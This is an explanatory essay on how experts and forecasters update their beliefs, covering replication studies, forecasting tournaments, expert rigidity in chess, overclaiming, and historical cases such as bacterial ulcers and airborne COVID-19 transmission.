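In the 2010s, groups of psychology laboratories began jointly repeating well-known experiments with large samples. Three of these projects, called Many Labs 1 to 3, repeated 51 prominent findings and confirmed about 55% of them. McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, used such projects to test 1,096 psychologists, from graduate students to professors. Before the results were public, each psychologist read summaries of three original studies. They estimated the size of each effect and the chance that it was more than trivial, meaning a difference between two groups of at least a tenth of a standard deviation (1.5 points on an IQ test). A year or more later, they read the replication results and answered again.

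To work out how far each person should have updated, McDiarmid turned that person's first answers into a bell curve of the effect sizes they thought possible. He drew a second curve from the replication's result and margin of error, then averaged the two, giving more weight to the narrower one. In his example, a psychologist's best guess is an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, and she is 85% sure the effect is not trivial. A large replication then finds an effect of 0.05. The replication's curve is about a third as wide as hers, so it gets more than eight times the weight, and her confidence should fall to 27%.

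| What the replication implied | Average confidence before | After | Under Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence should fall | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| Confidence should rise | 68% | 80% | 97% |

On average, the psychologists lowered their confidence in a published finding by about 60% of the required amount when a replication failed to support it, and raised it by about 40% of the required amount when a replication did. So they were not especially reluctant to give up a published finding.

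A shortfall of this size reduces accuracy less than it might seem to, because the Brier penalty depends on the square of the error. If the right figure is 5%, someone who stays at 63% adds about 0.34 to her expected score, while someone who moves to 28% adds about 0.05. Making 60% of the required change therefore removes 84% of the penalty, whereas a hedgehog who makes 19% of it removes about a third.

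McDiarmid's benchmark also assumes that the psychologists fully trusted the replications. They might reasonably have thought that a replication was badly run, or too different from the original to be evidence about it. Someone whose confidence falls from 63% to 28%, when a trusted result would lower it to 5%, is behaving roughly as if there were a 40% chance that the replication was uninformative. For the results that should have raised confidence, the figure is about 60%. Both are very high for large studies that many laboratories ran together. McDiarmid also looked separately at cases where people had given the replication the best possible ratings for quality and similarity to the original. Their confidence fell to 17% when it should have fallen to 4%, and rose to 83% when it should have risen to 98%. Distrust therefore probably explains some of the shortfall, but not all of it.

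He found little sign that the psychologists were protecting their favourite findings. He had asked some of them beforehand how they would react to different possible results, and they later updated slightly more than they had predicted. They did not become clearly more critical of a replication's methods after it went against them. Among people who began equally confident, those who most wanted a finding to hold up ended only a little more confident than the rest. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about intellectual humility updated slightly more, but those who considered themselves experts on bias did not.

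Protzko and Simons (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *How do scientists update their beliefs?*, a study of scientists who were collecting the data for such projects themselves. A later conference abstract, *How do Researchers Update Their Beliefs?*, reports that the 214 scientists changed their beliefs too much. Their belief in the hypothesis fell sharply when a result was not statistically significant, and the size of the effect made little difference.

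Both groups may have been using rules of thumb that make people update too much in some cases and too little in others. *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?* (2023) found that only about 2% of the researchers tested combined results by Bayesian inference. Many counted the significant studies instead, and overestimated the support for a theory if at least one was significant. Suppose four replications each have an 80% chance of a significant result if the theory is true and a 5% chance if it is false, and exactly one is significant. That outcome has a probability of about 2.6% if the theory is true and 17% if it is false, so the odds on the theory should fall by a factor of nearly seven. Someone who only counts significant results might call the same evidence mixed, or even mildly encouraging.

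The order of the studies can matter too. *Do Researchers Anchor Their Beliefs on the Outcome of an Initial Study?* found that both undergraduates and academics gave too much weight to the last result they saw, contrary to the hypothesis that they would cling to the first.

### Policymakers and good news

Psychologists mostly updated their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough. People who work on aid programmes seem instead to react too similarly to strong and weak evidence. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops and head offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government officials, and the rest were split almost equally between aid-agency staff and researchers.

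Each participant considered a programme to get more children into school, in a place where 90% were already enrolled, and spread probabilities over its possible effects. The researchers then showed them invented results that were better or worse than they had expected, with narrow margins of error, wide ones or none. Under Bayes' rule, if everything follows a bell curve,

new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − old estimate)

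where k is the variance of the person's old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the result. Someone who expects a rise of 3 points, with a standard deviation of 1, might see a study that finds 5. If the study's standard error is also 1, k is 0.5 and her new estimate should be 4. If the standard error is 2, k is 0.2 and she should move only to 3.4.

The participants gave more weight to good news than to bad, and adjusted too little for differences in precision. Vivalt and Coville estimate how far off someone with both habits would be after six studies, a typical number for a topic in development economics. She would be slightly too optimistic, expecting an effect of 4.5 points when the evidence justified 4.1. She would also be much too confident, with a 95% range 2.2 points wide when it should be 3.2.

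The evidence for both habits is somewhat shaky. Only 55% of the answers gave a k between 0 and 1. In the rest, people moved away from the result or beyond it, perhaps because they found the on-screen sliders awkward. Among answers between 0 and 1, the good-news effect was small enough to be due to chance, and it was clear only when the researchers included some answers outside that range. The neglect of precision was statistically significant in one of three analyses. People can apparently take imprecision into account when they have a decision to make. When participants divided a small sum of real money between programmes, those who saw wide margins of error gave 8.4 percentage points less to cash transfers and 5.7 points more to further research.

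Officials, aid workers and researchers did not differ measurably in how they updated, but they started with different expectations. The officials expected the largest effects and gave narrower ranges than the researchers, although they knew less about the studies. A minister's adviser and an academic may therefore disagree after reading the same evaluation, even if both update in the same way. In a related experiment, people updated more closely in line with Bayes' rule when they saw sample sizes than when they saw the equivalent confidence intervals.

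### Economic and business forecasters

Forecasters in economics and business also underreact to some news and overreact to other news. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, cite research showing that professional economic forecasters are often inattentive and that financial markets often overreact to news. Both errors can occur in the same group at once. Suppose news justifies raising an inflation forecast by one point, but six out of ten economists haven't looked at it yet and the other four raise their forecasts by 1.5 points. The average forecast rises by only 0.6 points, so the group has underreacted, although everyone who read the news overreacted. Advice to "update more" would help the six but make the other four less accurate.

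Companies have a similar problem when their planners adjust a computer model's forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues describe supply-chain research in which planners' large adjustments improved the forecasts but their small ones made them worse. The planners may have made the small changes mainly to show that they were paying attention.

### A debate that moved almost nobody

Unlike studies and news reports, which give people new data, a debate mostly gives them other people's arguments. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance that artificial intelligence would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a comparably lasting disaster. The concerned group, all subject experts, put the chance at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

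The two groups worked together to find questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Neither group moved much toward the other. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. They were closer on the very long run. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would do severe harm to humanity. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. (Four months of discussion in an earlier and larger tournament also changed few minds, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.)

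The groups' continued disagreement does not show that either refused to update. Their starting odds were about 1 to 4 and 1 to 832, which differ by a factor of about 200. Suppose something happened that was ten times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if it was not. The concerned group should then move from 20% to 71%, and the sceptics from 0.12% to 1.2%. The gap would grow from 20 points to 70, even though both groups had followed Bayes' rule.

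The discussions did give each side one piece of evidence, that well-informed people had heard its arguments and still disagreed. Anyone who thought the other group's judgment was as good as her own should have changed her view a lot in response. Those who kept their views must have thought the other side was less reliable on this question, or made the same mistake as the psychologists.

Scholars who work with their rivals seldom give up their theories either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of respondents said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group said they had learned when their own theory held and when their rival's did. That is a real change of belief, but asking them whether their theory is true would not reveal it.

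### The Good Judgment Project

None of these studies scored participants on later events, so they can't show whether people who update well make better predictions. The Good Judgment Project did score its participants this way. Tetlock, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and their colleagues set it up to compete in the IARPA tournament, which it won. *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, reports that the project's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors, which included a prediction market whose traders were intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

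The project also identified its best forecasters, put them in teams and combined everyone's forecasts by formula, so the margin doesn't measure the effect of updating alone. Mellers and her colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to different conditions to find out which of the project's methods worked.

The volunteers had to have a university degree or be about to get one. They chose which questions to answer, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would cease to be president of Syria by a certain date, and could change their probabilities at any time before the question closed. The project scored every day's forecast, so an out-of-date probability continued to hurt the forecaster's score. It used the doubled version of the Brier score, in which a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5.

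In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made in the tournament's first two years. Accurate forecasters tended to be more intelligent, to know more about politics and to think in a more actively open-minded way. The best of them saw forecasting as a skill that required practice, sustained effort and constant attention to the news.

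### Small, frequent revisions

Atanasov and colleagues then looked at how people revised their forecasts over all four years. Their main sample was 515 forecasters who worked alone and between them answered 481 questions. The average person made two forecasts per question, with the second about 20 percentage points away from the first. Superforecasters made about five per question and moved about 11 points at a time.

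A forecaster who happens to start near the right answer will score well and have little reason to change her mind, so small revisions could coincide with good scores on the same question purely by luck. To avoid this, the researchers randomly split each person's questions into two halves and measured habits on one half and accuracy on the other.

| Habit, measured on one half of the questions | Correlation with Brier score on the other half |
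|---|---|
| Previous Brier score | 0.75 |
| Average size of revisions | 0.45 |
| Number of forecasts per question | −0.32 |
| Share of forecasts that repeated the previous one | 0.04 |

People who revised often and in small steps tended to have lower Brier scores, which means their forecasts were more accurate. Past record still predicted accuracy much better than either habit did. But an employer can see within weeks how a new analyst revises her forecasts, while it may take years for those forecasts to come due.

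The differences in accuracy were moderate. In the researchers' model, where lower scores are better, an untrained forecaster with average habits scored 0.36. One who made 2.8 forecasts per question instead of the typical 1.7 scored 0.33, as did one whose revisions averaged 10 points instead of 20. People with both good habits scored 0.29, much better than the 0.43 of people with neither. About 85% of that gap came from discrimination and the rest from calibration. So the small, frequent updaters did better mainly because they could better tell which events would happen, not just because they stayed cautiously near the middle.

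Making small revisions and revising often seem to reflect different strengths. People who made small revisions were already more accurate on their first forecasts, so they had less to correct. They scored higher on tests of reasoning but did not log in more often or read more news. People who revised often were no more accurate than others at first but overtook them later. They knew more about politics, were more open-minded, logged in more often and clicked on more news links.

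Open-mindedness predicted almost nothing once the researchers controlled for revision habits and intelligence. It could still help, because if open-minded people do better by revising more often, comparing only people who revise equally often will hide the benefit.

### Would smaller steps help everyone?

Atanasov and colleagues tested whether forecasters should make smaller revisions by recalculating the forecasts as if everyone had revised less, or more, than they did. Shrinking all the revisions by up to 30% made the final forecasts up to 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20% to 30% improved the forecasts by about 0.3%. About 65% of forecasters would have gained from larger revisions and 25% from smaller ones. People who made small revisions did well because they had less need to revise, and they too should have revised slightly more.

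This suggests mild underreaction, but another test suggests overreaction. To check whether forecasters were reacting to noise, the researchers added up each forecaster's squared changes. For someone who updates correctly, that sum averages p(1 − p), where p is her first forecast. Forecasters who made large revisions exceeded this by 0.074 on average, and those who made small ones by only 0.006. The excess looks like overreaction to news, but it can also come from an overconfident first forecast. Someone who says 90% when the right figure is 70%, and never revises, will average 0.25 when the final jump to 1 or 0 is included. That is well above the 0.09 expected from her first forecast, even though she has not overreacted to anything. Overconfident first forecasts would therefore explain why the large revisers exceeded the expected sum and yet would mostly have done better by moving further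 from where they began.

Another problem is that many of the questions rewarded small, frequent revisions almost automatically. About 73% were about whether something would happen by a deadline, or otherwise depended on timing, and ended with no change. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in the next 100 days, and is equally likely on any of them, the chance falls to about 11% if it has not happened after 50 days, and to about 2% after 90. A forecaster who lowers the estimate by a percentage point or two every week or so will score well without reading any news.

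When Atanasov and colleagues analysed the remaining questions separately, frequent revision was still associated with better scores, nearly as strongly as before. The link between small revisions and better scores was only about a third as strong and could have been due to chance. Only 165 people had answered enough of those questions to be included, so the test was weak. Even so, the case for small revisions is less secure than the overall results suggest.

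### What the training experiment showed

These links between habits and accuracy are all correlations. People who revise often may be accurate because revising helps, because they read more news, or because they care more about the subject and would have done well anyway. Their first forecasts were not unusually accurate, which is some evidence against the last explanation, since people who were already better at forecasting should have started ahead.

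The project's training provides better evidence about cause because it was assigned at random. About half of the forecasters took a course lasting roughly an hour. It taught them to start from how often similar events had happened in the past, average estimates from different sources, and revise when new information arrived. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the training module, called CHAMPS KNOW, improved accuracy by about 8% to 10% in each season of the four years. Atanasov and colleagues calculate that this improvement was as large as that from an increase of about 1.5 standard deviations in reasoning ability.

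People who took the training course also made revisions that were 12% smaller, although nobody had told them to. They revised 15% more often, but a difference that large could arise by chance about 7% of the time. The researchers estimated that smaller revisions accounted for 29% of the benefit of training and more frequent revisions for 17%, although the second figure could be zero.

The experiment shows that training improved accuracy, but not that smaller revisions did, because it randomized who took the course and not how much each person revised. If the course mainly taught people to start from a sensible base rate, their first forecasts would have been better, which would have made them more accurate overall and their revisions smaller. The 29% estimate would then measure the benefit of better first forecasts. The recalculated forecasts support this reading, since shrinking people's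 revisions without improving their first forecasts made their forecasts less accurate.

### An experiment on revising itself

To find out whether revising helps, researchers would have to assign it at random. They could give each forecaster a set of questions that stay open for three months and randomly assign each question to one of three schedules. On some questions, she would read a weekly news summary and state a new probability each time. On others, she would read the weekly summaries but make no forecast until the last day. On the rest, she would receive all the summaries together on the last day. She would make a final forecast on every question that day, and the researchers would score only those final forecasts.

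Comparing each forecaster with herself would cancel out differences in intelligence, knowledge and enthusiasm. If she did best on the questions where she had revised her forecast every week, revising itself would explain some of the improvement. If weekly reading without forecasting worked just as well, the benefit would come from following the news. If all three schedules gave the same result, frequent updaters would gain only from having the latest information, and an expert who rarely thinks about a question could catch up by reading the file before she answers.

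Such an experiment would still not settle how large a revision should be, because that depends on the field. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where information arrives in a few large pieces, as it does in professional sport and clinical drug trials. For two years, while almost nothing is published about a new drug, an analyst might reasonably give it a 50% chance of working. If a large, well-run trial then finds no benefit, she should drop to perhaps 5% that day. A colleague who prides himself on small revisions and moves only to 40% will be far too high.

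## Why experts become closed-minded

An analyst who barely changes her mind after a decisive drug trial may have misjudged how much the trial should count. She may also have stopped listening to evidence against her view. Psychologists have proposed several reasons why experts do this, including that other people allow them to.

### Permission to be dogmatic

*When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition* (Ottati, Price and colleagues, 2015) proposed that social norms entitle experts to be fairly dogmatic. Experts have already thought hard about their subject, so other people don't expect them to consider every objection again. Someone who comes to feel like an expert then takes advantage of this permission. The researchers called this the earned dogmatism effect and reported six experiments in support of it. Goldhill's *Science says those who think they are experts...*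 puts the total at 272 participants.

Some of the experiments tested what people will accept from an expert. Business Insider's *There's a surprising danger to becoming an expert in your field* describes one in which 34 online workers read about Jason, who had lost patience with political opinions he disagreed with. Half read that Jason was an expert in politics, and half that he knew very little about it. Those who read that he was an expert thought his attitude was more justified.

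Other experiments tried to make the participants themselves feel like experts. Fifty people took either an easy or a hard general-knowledge quiz. One of the easy questions was which country gave the United States the Statue of Liberty. They then rated their agreement with statements such as "I am open to considering other viewpoints". Those who had taken the easy quiz described themselves as less open-minded than those who had taken the hard one. The Psychologist's *Digest, December 2015* (2015) adds that people who took the hard quiz felt more insecure and irritable. Those moods usually make people more closed-minded, so they cannot explain the result.

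The experiments averaged about 45 people each. If the true effect were half a standard deviation, an experiment that split 45 people into two groups would detect it a little more than a third of the time, and six such experiments would all detect it about once in 400 tries. The true effect may be much larger, but the published results may also look more consistent than they should.

The quiz experiment also had no group that skipped the quiz, so the easy quiz may have made people dogmatic, or the hard one may have made them humble. Answering questions on Reddit in *Science AMA Series* (Open-Minded_Experts, 2015), two of the researchers agreed that the effect could be described as humility among people who have just learned how little they know. They also said they had used people's reports of their own open-mindedness because it was hard to find a good measure of behaviour. A person who has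 just failed a quiz might say she is open to other views and then ignore them.

The title of the direct replications that Calin-Jageman published in 2018, listed in his CV (Calin-Jageman, 2023), states that the effect "occurs only with some manipulations of expertise". This is a problem for the theory. If feeling like an expert is enough to make people closed-minded, it should not matter how researchers produce the feeling. The experiments about Jason and those with quizzes also support different claims, since people may readily excuse a dogmatic expert without becoming dogmatic themselves after an easy quiz.

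None of these experiments tested real experts. Someone who has answered a few easy questions has not spent years learning a subject and discovering their own mistakes about it. In a later chapter, *Political Expertise and Open-Minded Cognition*, Ottati, Wilson and colleagues (2018) still held that feeling expert makes people more dogmatic, but described the evidence on actual political knowledge as mixed. Knowledgeable people are more likely to correct for cues that might bias their judgment of politicians, but they are also more likely to remember facts about a candidate that fit the candidate's party.

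### The familiar move in chess

The Einstellung effect occurs when a familiar solution keeps people from noticing a better one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water in jugs. After five puzzles that required the same long method, more than 80% of his participants kept using it on puzzles that also had a short solution. On a puzzle that only the short method could solve, 64% of them failed, compared with 5% of people who had not practised the long method. In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) studied the effect in chess, where ratings measure skill, so researchers can compare real experts of different strengths.

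Earlier researchers had claimed that experts are especially prone to such rigidity. In one study, bridge experts had more trouble than novices adapting when the researchers changed the basic rules. Bilalić and his colleagues replied that bridge with different rules is a different game, and nobody is an expert at it yet. They wanted to test experts on the game the experts knew.

In their first experiment, White could force checkmate in five moves by a well-known sequence called smothered mate, or in three moves by a less familiar one. The researchers gave 34 strong players unlimited time to find the shortest win. Players who missed the three-move mate then saw the position again with one black bishop moved, so that only the shorter mate worked. The researchers also gave this second version to 24 weaker players.

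| Playing strength | Found the short mate when it was the only one | Found it when smothered mate was also possible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class C (average rated player) | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Class B | 13% | 0% | 13 |
| Class A | 63% | 0% | 63 |
| Candidate master | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Master | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| International master | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| Grandmaster | 100% (assumed) | 100% | 0 |

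The familiar checkmate made strong players perform like much weaker ones. When a position contained both the familiar mate and a shorter one, international masters found the shorter one about as often as Class A players did when it was the only mate. Class A players are rated about 600 points lower, or three standard deviations, and a player that much weaker would normally score about 3% of the points against the stronger one.

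The last column shows how much the familiar solution hurt each group's performance. The effect was small for weak players, who could rarely find the short mate anyway. It was largest for candidate masters, who knew enough to find both mates but stopped at the first. Above that level, it shrank as players got stronger. In that sense, rigidity peaked in the middle of these groups, although a candidate master is already about three standard deviations above the average rated player. But the chance of finding the best move never fell as skill rose, so the strongest player available was still the best one to ask.

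The exact percentages are less certain than they look. Only six grandmasters took part, and the researchers' statistical model gives an average grandmaster a 64% chance of finding the short mate. The zeros for the three weakest groups come from an extra check on "a number of" weaker players, all of whom failed. The candidate masters had also studied a nearly identical position before they saw the second version, which may have made it easier.

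A second experiment used more ordinary positions and found a similar pattern. On four hard problems, 92% of grandmasters and international masters found the better move, compared with 69% of masters and 35% of candidate masters. All the players solved a fifth, easier problem, so even candidate masters were rigid only when the better move was hard to see. In a third experiment, 12 specialists in one opening had to reconsider a plan they had just correctly rejected in a similar position. Four of the five grandmasters did, but none of the other seven players did.

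In the first experiment, all the players looked for a shorter mate after seeing the familiar one, and those who missed it searched for about as long as those who found it, usually less than ten seconds. Eye-tracking later suggested why some missed it. *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) reports that a player's first idea directs her attention to information that fits it, even while she believes she is looking for alternatives. If the same thing happens to a scholar looking for evidence against her theory, she could miss most of it and still honestly describe herself as open-minded, so a questionnaire would not detect the problem.

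Other experts underestimated the effect. The researchers showed both solutions of the first problem to 12 strong players, who predicted that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter mate. Only 18% of masters and none of the candidate masters did. People who already know the better answer apparently find it hard to imagine missing it.

If someone had pointed out the three-move mate, these players could have checked it in seconds and would surely have accepted it, so they were not dogmatic in the sense of refusing to change their minds. In Baron's terms, their search failed, but there is no sign that their inference did. A colleague with different habits might be enough to correct this kind of rigidity, but would be less help to an expert who hears the objection and dismisses it.

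### Entrenchment

In *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, Erik Dane proposes that experience can make people inflexible through cognitive entrenchment, in which their schemas, the organised knowledge they use to understand their field, become very stable. He argues that entrenchment depends on their task environment and where they direct their attention, as well as how much expertise they have, so experts can avoid it.

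Hatano and Inagaki's farmer and greenhouse amateur illustrate the point about environments. Both may have decades of experience, but only the farmer has had to keep changing his methods. The chess results also fit, since strong players constantly meet new positions and lose games when they misread one. But Dane's paper is theoretical, and neither example tests whether varied work keeps people flexible.

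Evidence from business is suggestive at best. European CEO's *Why expertise can lead to bad decision-making* reports a 2016 study in which boards with many experts were more likely to harm a company's chances of success. John Almandoz, who co-wrote the study, suggested that cognitive entrenchment might explain this. But companies that face unusual risks might recruit more experts, and board members might defer to the experts among them. Either could produce the same result even if the experts were flexible.

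### Claiming to know what does not exist

An expert may also stop looking for information because she thinks she already has it. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning tested for an extreme case of this called overclaiming, which means saying one knows about things that do not exist.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* describes a study in which 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and their knowledge of 15 financial terms, three of which were made up, such as "pre-rated stocks". People who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed more knowledge of the made-up terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. In another experiment, the researchers warned some participants that the list contained made-up terms. Fradera (2015), in *Experts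 are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do*, reports that the warning made people more cautious overall, but those who considered themselves experts still overclaimed more. So they were probably not just trying to impress the researchers.

In the last experiment, people took an easy geography quiz, a hard one or none. Those who took the easy quiz claimed more knowledge of places that do not exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon, than either of the other groups did. Because one group took no quiz, this result is better evidence that feeling expert has an effect of its own than the earned dogmatism experiment is.

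Fradera's title says that experts are prone to overclaiming, but the 2015 experiments were mainly about people who felt expert. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) later separated feeling expert from being knowledgeable. In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, they combined 17 of their own studies and also compared experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology. People who knew more about a topic overclaimed less, and knowledge reduced overclaiming most among those who considered themselves experts. The researchers suggest that knowledgeable people recognise real terms fairly automatically, while others deliberate and may convince themselves that an invented term is familiar.

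They describe the protection as modest. A physician who knows a lot and knows that she does is therefore subject to two opposite influences. The risk of closed-mindedness should be greatest when she overestimates her knowledge, as she might when commenting on another specialty or when she has not kept up with her own.

Other research also finds that real experts know their limits better than most people, though imperfectly. Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, found that experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment were generally less overconfident than nonexperts. But *The Curse of Expertise* reports that more educated people overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own college major, although they judged themselves accurately on other familiar topics. They may have remembered once understanding the material without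 noticing how much they had forgotten. An expert could test herself by writing out a full explanation, which is how the participants discovered the gaps in their knowledge.

### Rewards for certainty

Experts may also keep a position because changing it would hurt their careers. The experiment with Jason suggests that audiences forgive an expert for being dogmatic, and television producers may prefer confident guests. This could help explain why Tetlock found well-known experts somewhat less accurate than obscure ones. The Tokyo fund managers Tschoegl described are a more direct example, since they saw no value in a hedgehog who moved toward the consensus.

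Whether an expert benefits from withdrawing a published claim depends partly on how likely anyone is to check it. Suppose new evidence has lowered her confidence in the claim to 36%. She would lose 10 units of reputation by withdrawing it, and 25 if she were later proved wrong. If someone is certain to find out the truth, standing by the claim carries an expected loss of 0.64 × 25, or 16 units, so she should withdraw it. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone will find out, the expected loss falls to 8 units, and she does better to say nothing. She will then seem closed-minded to her audience, even though she may have updated her private belief correctly.

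Concern for reputation probably doesn't fully explain why experts become rigid. Tetlock's hedgehogs barely changed their minds after their forecasts failed, and they made excuses to him even though he had promised them anonymity. Some may have been defending views they had already taken in public, but others probably believed their own excuses.

The public does not always think less of experts who admit faults. *No harm in being self-corrective* found that people considered researchers more trustworthy and credible when they criticised their own work and said they would reform their practices. Experts who expect a correction to ruin their reputation may therefore be wrong about the public, though employers, funders and rivals may be less forgiving.

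Doubt can also accompany better work. The Psychologist describes a study of 70 Norwegian psychotherapists and 255 of their clients. Clients' problems with other people improved more when their therapist had professional doubts, such as worrying about doing more harm than good. Therapists who had these doubts and were also kind to themselves got the best results. The study doesn't prove that doubt made the therapists better, but a clinic that hired only the most self-assured applicants might turn away some of its best candidates.

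### Whether deeper expertise makes people more rigid

Once chess players are strong enough to know the familiar solutions, further expertise makes them less rigid. Familiar ideas hinder mid-level players most, because they know enough to have a good first idea but often fail to get past it. Bilalić and his colleagues conclude that the remedy for inflexibility is more expertise, and they are probably right about chess.

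It is harder to tell what happens in other fields, because there can be good reasons to respond slowly to new evidence. Scientific American's *Why Too Much Experience Can Backfire* argues that people become more inclined to justify their past choices as they gain experience. Its example is how doctors responded to a 2006 US Food and Drug Administration warning about unapproved uses of drug-eluting stents, which are tubes that hold arteries open and release medicine.

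An experienced doctor might reasonably react less to such a warning. Suppose 2% of patients have a serious complication if the warning is right and 0.5% if it is wrong. If a doctor has treated 20 patients without a serious complication, her odds that the warning is right should fall by about a quarter. If she has treated 300, they should fall by a factor of nearly 100. But this assumes she would have heard about any complications. If they tend to appear months later, when the patients are seeing someone else, her 300 successes are much weaker evidence than they seem, and she may be confident for a bad reason even if she is willing to learn.

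Political experts get even less clear feedback. In Tetlock's study, specialised knowledge helped foxes but hurt hedgehogs, so more knowledge may make a person more flexible or give her more ways to defend what she already thinks, depending on how she uses it. No study has tested political experts at as many skill levels as the chess players, so there is little basis for saying they are also most rigid at intermediate levels.

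## When professions resisted new evidence, wrongly and rightly

When a whole profession rejects a new claim, it may take years to learn who was right. By then people tend to judge the experts by the outcome, so they blame an expert who rejected a true claim while the evidence for it was poor, and credit one who rejected a false claim without looking at the evidence. It is fairer to ask what each expert should have believed at each stage, given what was known at the time.

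### Bacteria and stomach ulcers

In the usual story, two Australian doctors, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, discovered in the early 1980s that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, and dogmatic specialists ignored them. "Nobody believed them", according to *Publish or perish*, so Marshall swallowed the bacteria to prove it. Tanenbaum (2005), in *Delayed Gratification*, writes that decades passed before most doctors prescribed antibiotics for ulcers.

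The specialists believed that ulcers come from too much stomach acid, and they had good evidence for it. Science-Based Medicine, a medical blog, reports that acid-suppressing treatments healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo. But the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped the treatment.

Bacterial theories of ulcers had also failed before. Early in the twentieth century, researchers blamed several kinds of bacteria, but others could not repeat their results. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the medical literature of the decade before 1954 and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the theory. Many writers think a single misleading study ended it that year. Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs, but his method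 was unsuited to detecting the kind that matters. Kevin Zollman had used Palmer's study as a real example of what his simulations describe, a bad result that reaches everyone and ends the search too early. If Radomski and colleagues are right, the study is not an example of this.

At first, Marshall and Warren had a correlation. In *Ulcers and Bacteria I*, the philosopher Paul Thagard (1997) describes their 1982 study of 100 patients, in which all 13 with an ulcer just below the stomach also had a spiral bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*. But the ulcers might have come first and given the bacteria a place to grow. Marshall's experiment on himself did not settle this, because his stomach became inflamed but he recovered before he could get an ulcer.

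Better evidence came from treatment. In a trial published in 1988, ulcers returned within a year in 84% of the patients who still had the infection and 21% of those whose infection had cleared. Critics pointed out that the most successful treatment included bismuth, which might protect the stomach in some other way. In 1993 Austrian researchers left out the bismuth, and antibiotics still prevented most ulcers from returning.

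Thagard doubts that anyone could put non-arbitrary probabilities on all this. The figures below only illustrate how a reasonable specialist's confidence might have grown.

| Evidence | How many times likelier if bacteria cause ulcers | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | | 5% |
| 1984: the infection is common in ulcer patients | 4 | 17% |
| 1988: ulcers return less often once the infection has gone | 8 | 63% |
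| 1993: antibiotics work without bismuth | 20 | 97% |

A specialist who started with 1% confidence would have reached only 24% in 1988, but 87% in 1993. In February 1994, a US National Institutes of Health panel recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection (*Helicobacter Pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease*, 1994). So official advice changed ten years after Marshall and Warren published their study, but only about a year after researchers answered the main objection.

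In the sequel, *Ulcers and Bacteria II*, Thagard calls the evidence of the mid-1980s "meager" and says that even sympathetic gastroenterologists disliked hearing Marshall push the theory without careful experiments. Walter Peterson, one of the sceptics, told Good Morning America that Marshall "came across as a zealot". Microbiologists, who had no theory of ulcers to defend, took Marshall's theory seriously as early as 1983. That suggests the acid doctrine made gastroenterologists slower to do so, though they also knew more about the evidence for acid.

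The popular story fits ordinary doctors better than researchers. In 1996 many were still prescribing antacids alone, and some first heard about antibiotics from their patients. Many doctors rely on newsletters and drug company announcements instead of reading clinical trials, and the antibiotics were cheap generics that companies had little reason to promote. A doctor who has never heard of a trial isn't being dogmatic, but her patient is no better off than if she were.

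### The spread of COVID-19

Early in 2020 the main public health agencies held that COVID-19 spread through droplets that people cough or sneeze out and that fall to the ground within a metre or two. On 11 February the head of the World Health Organization (WHO) called the virus airborne at a press conference, then corrected himself. On 28 March the WHO tweeted "COVID-19 is NOT airborne". *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* notes that the tweet came during a worldwide shortage of protective equipment, which the WHO thought some countries were using too freely.

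The doctrine was more than a century old. In 1910 Charles Chapin, an influential American health official, argued that diseases rarely spread through the air over any distance, and worried that people who feared the air would neglect to wash their hands. Later textbooks classed particles larger than about 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) as "droplets", which fall quickly, and smaller ones as "aerosols", which float. *How did we get here* explains that this cutoff does not fit the physics. A droplet 5 micrometres across sinks through still air at less than a millimetre a second, so it takes about half an hour to reach the floor from head height. Droplets that land within seconds are closer to 100 micrometres across.

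People mostly caught the disease from someone nearby, as both theories predicted. Aerosols, like cigarette smoke, are thickest near the person breathing them out. So although officials could cite close-range infection as evidence, its likelihood ratio was near 1. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* makes the related criticism that the agencies assumed how the virus spread without testing it.

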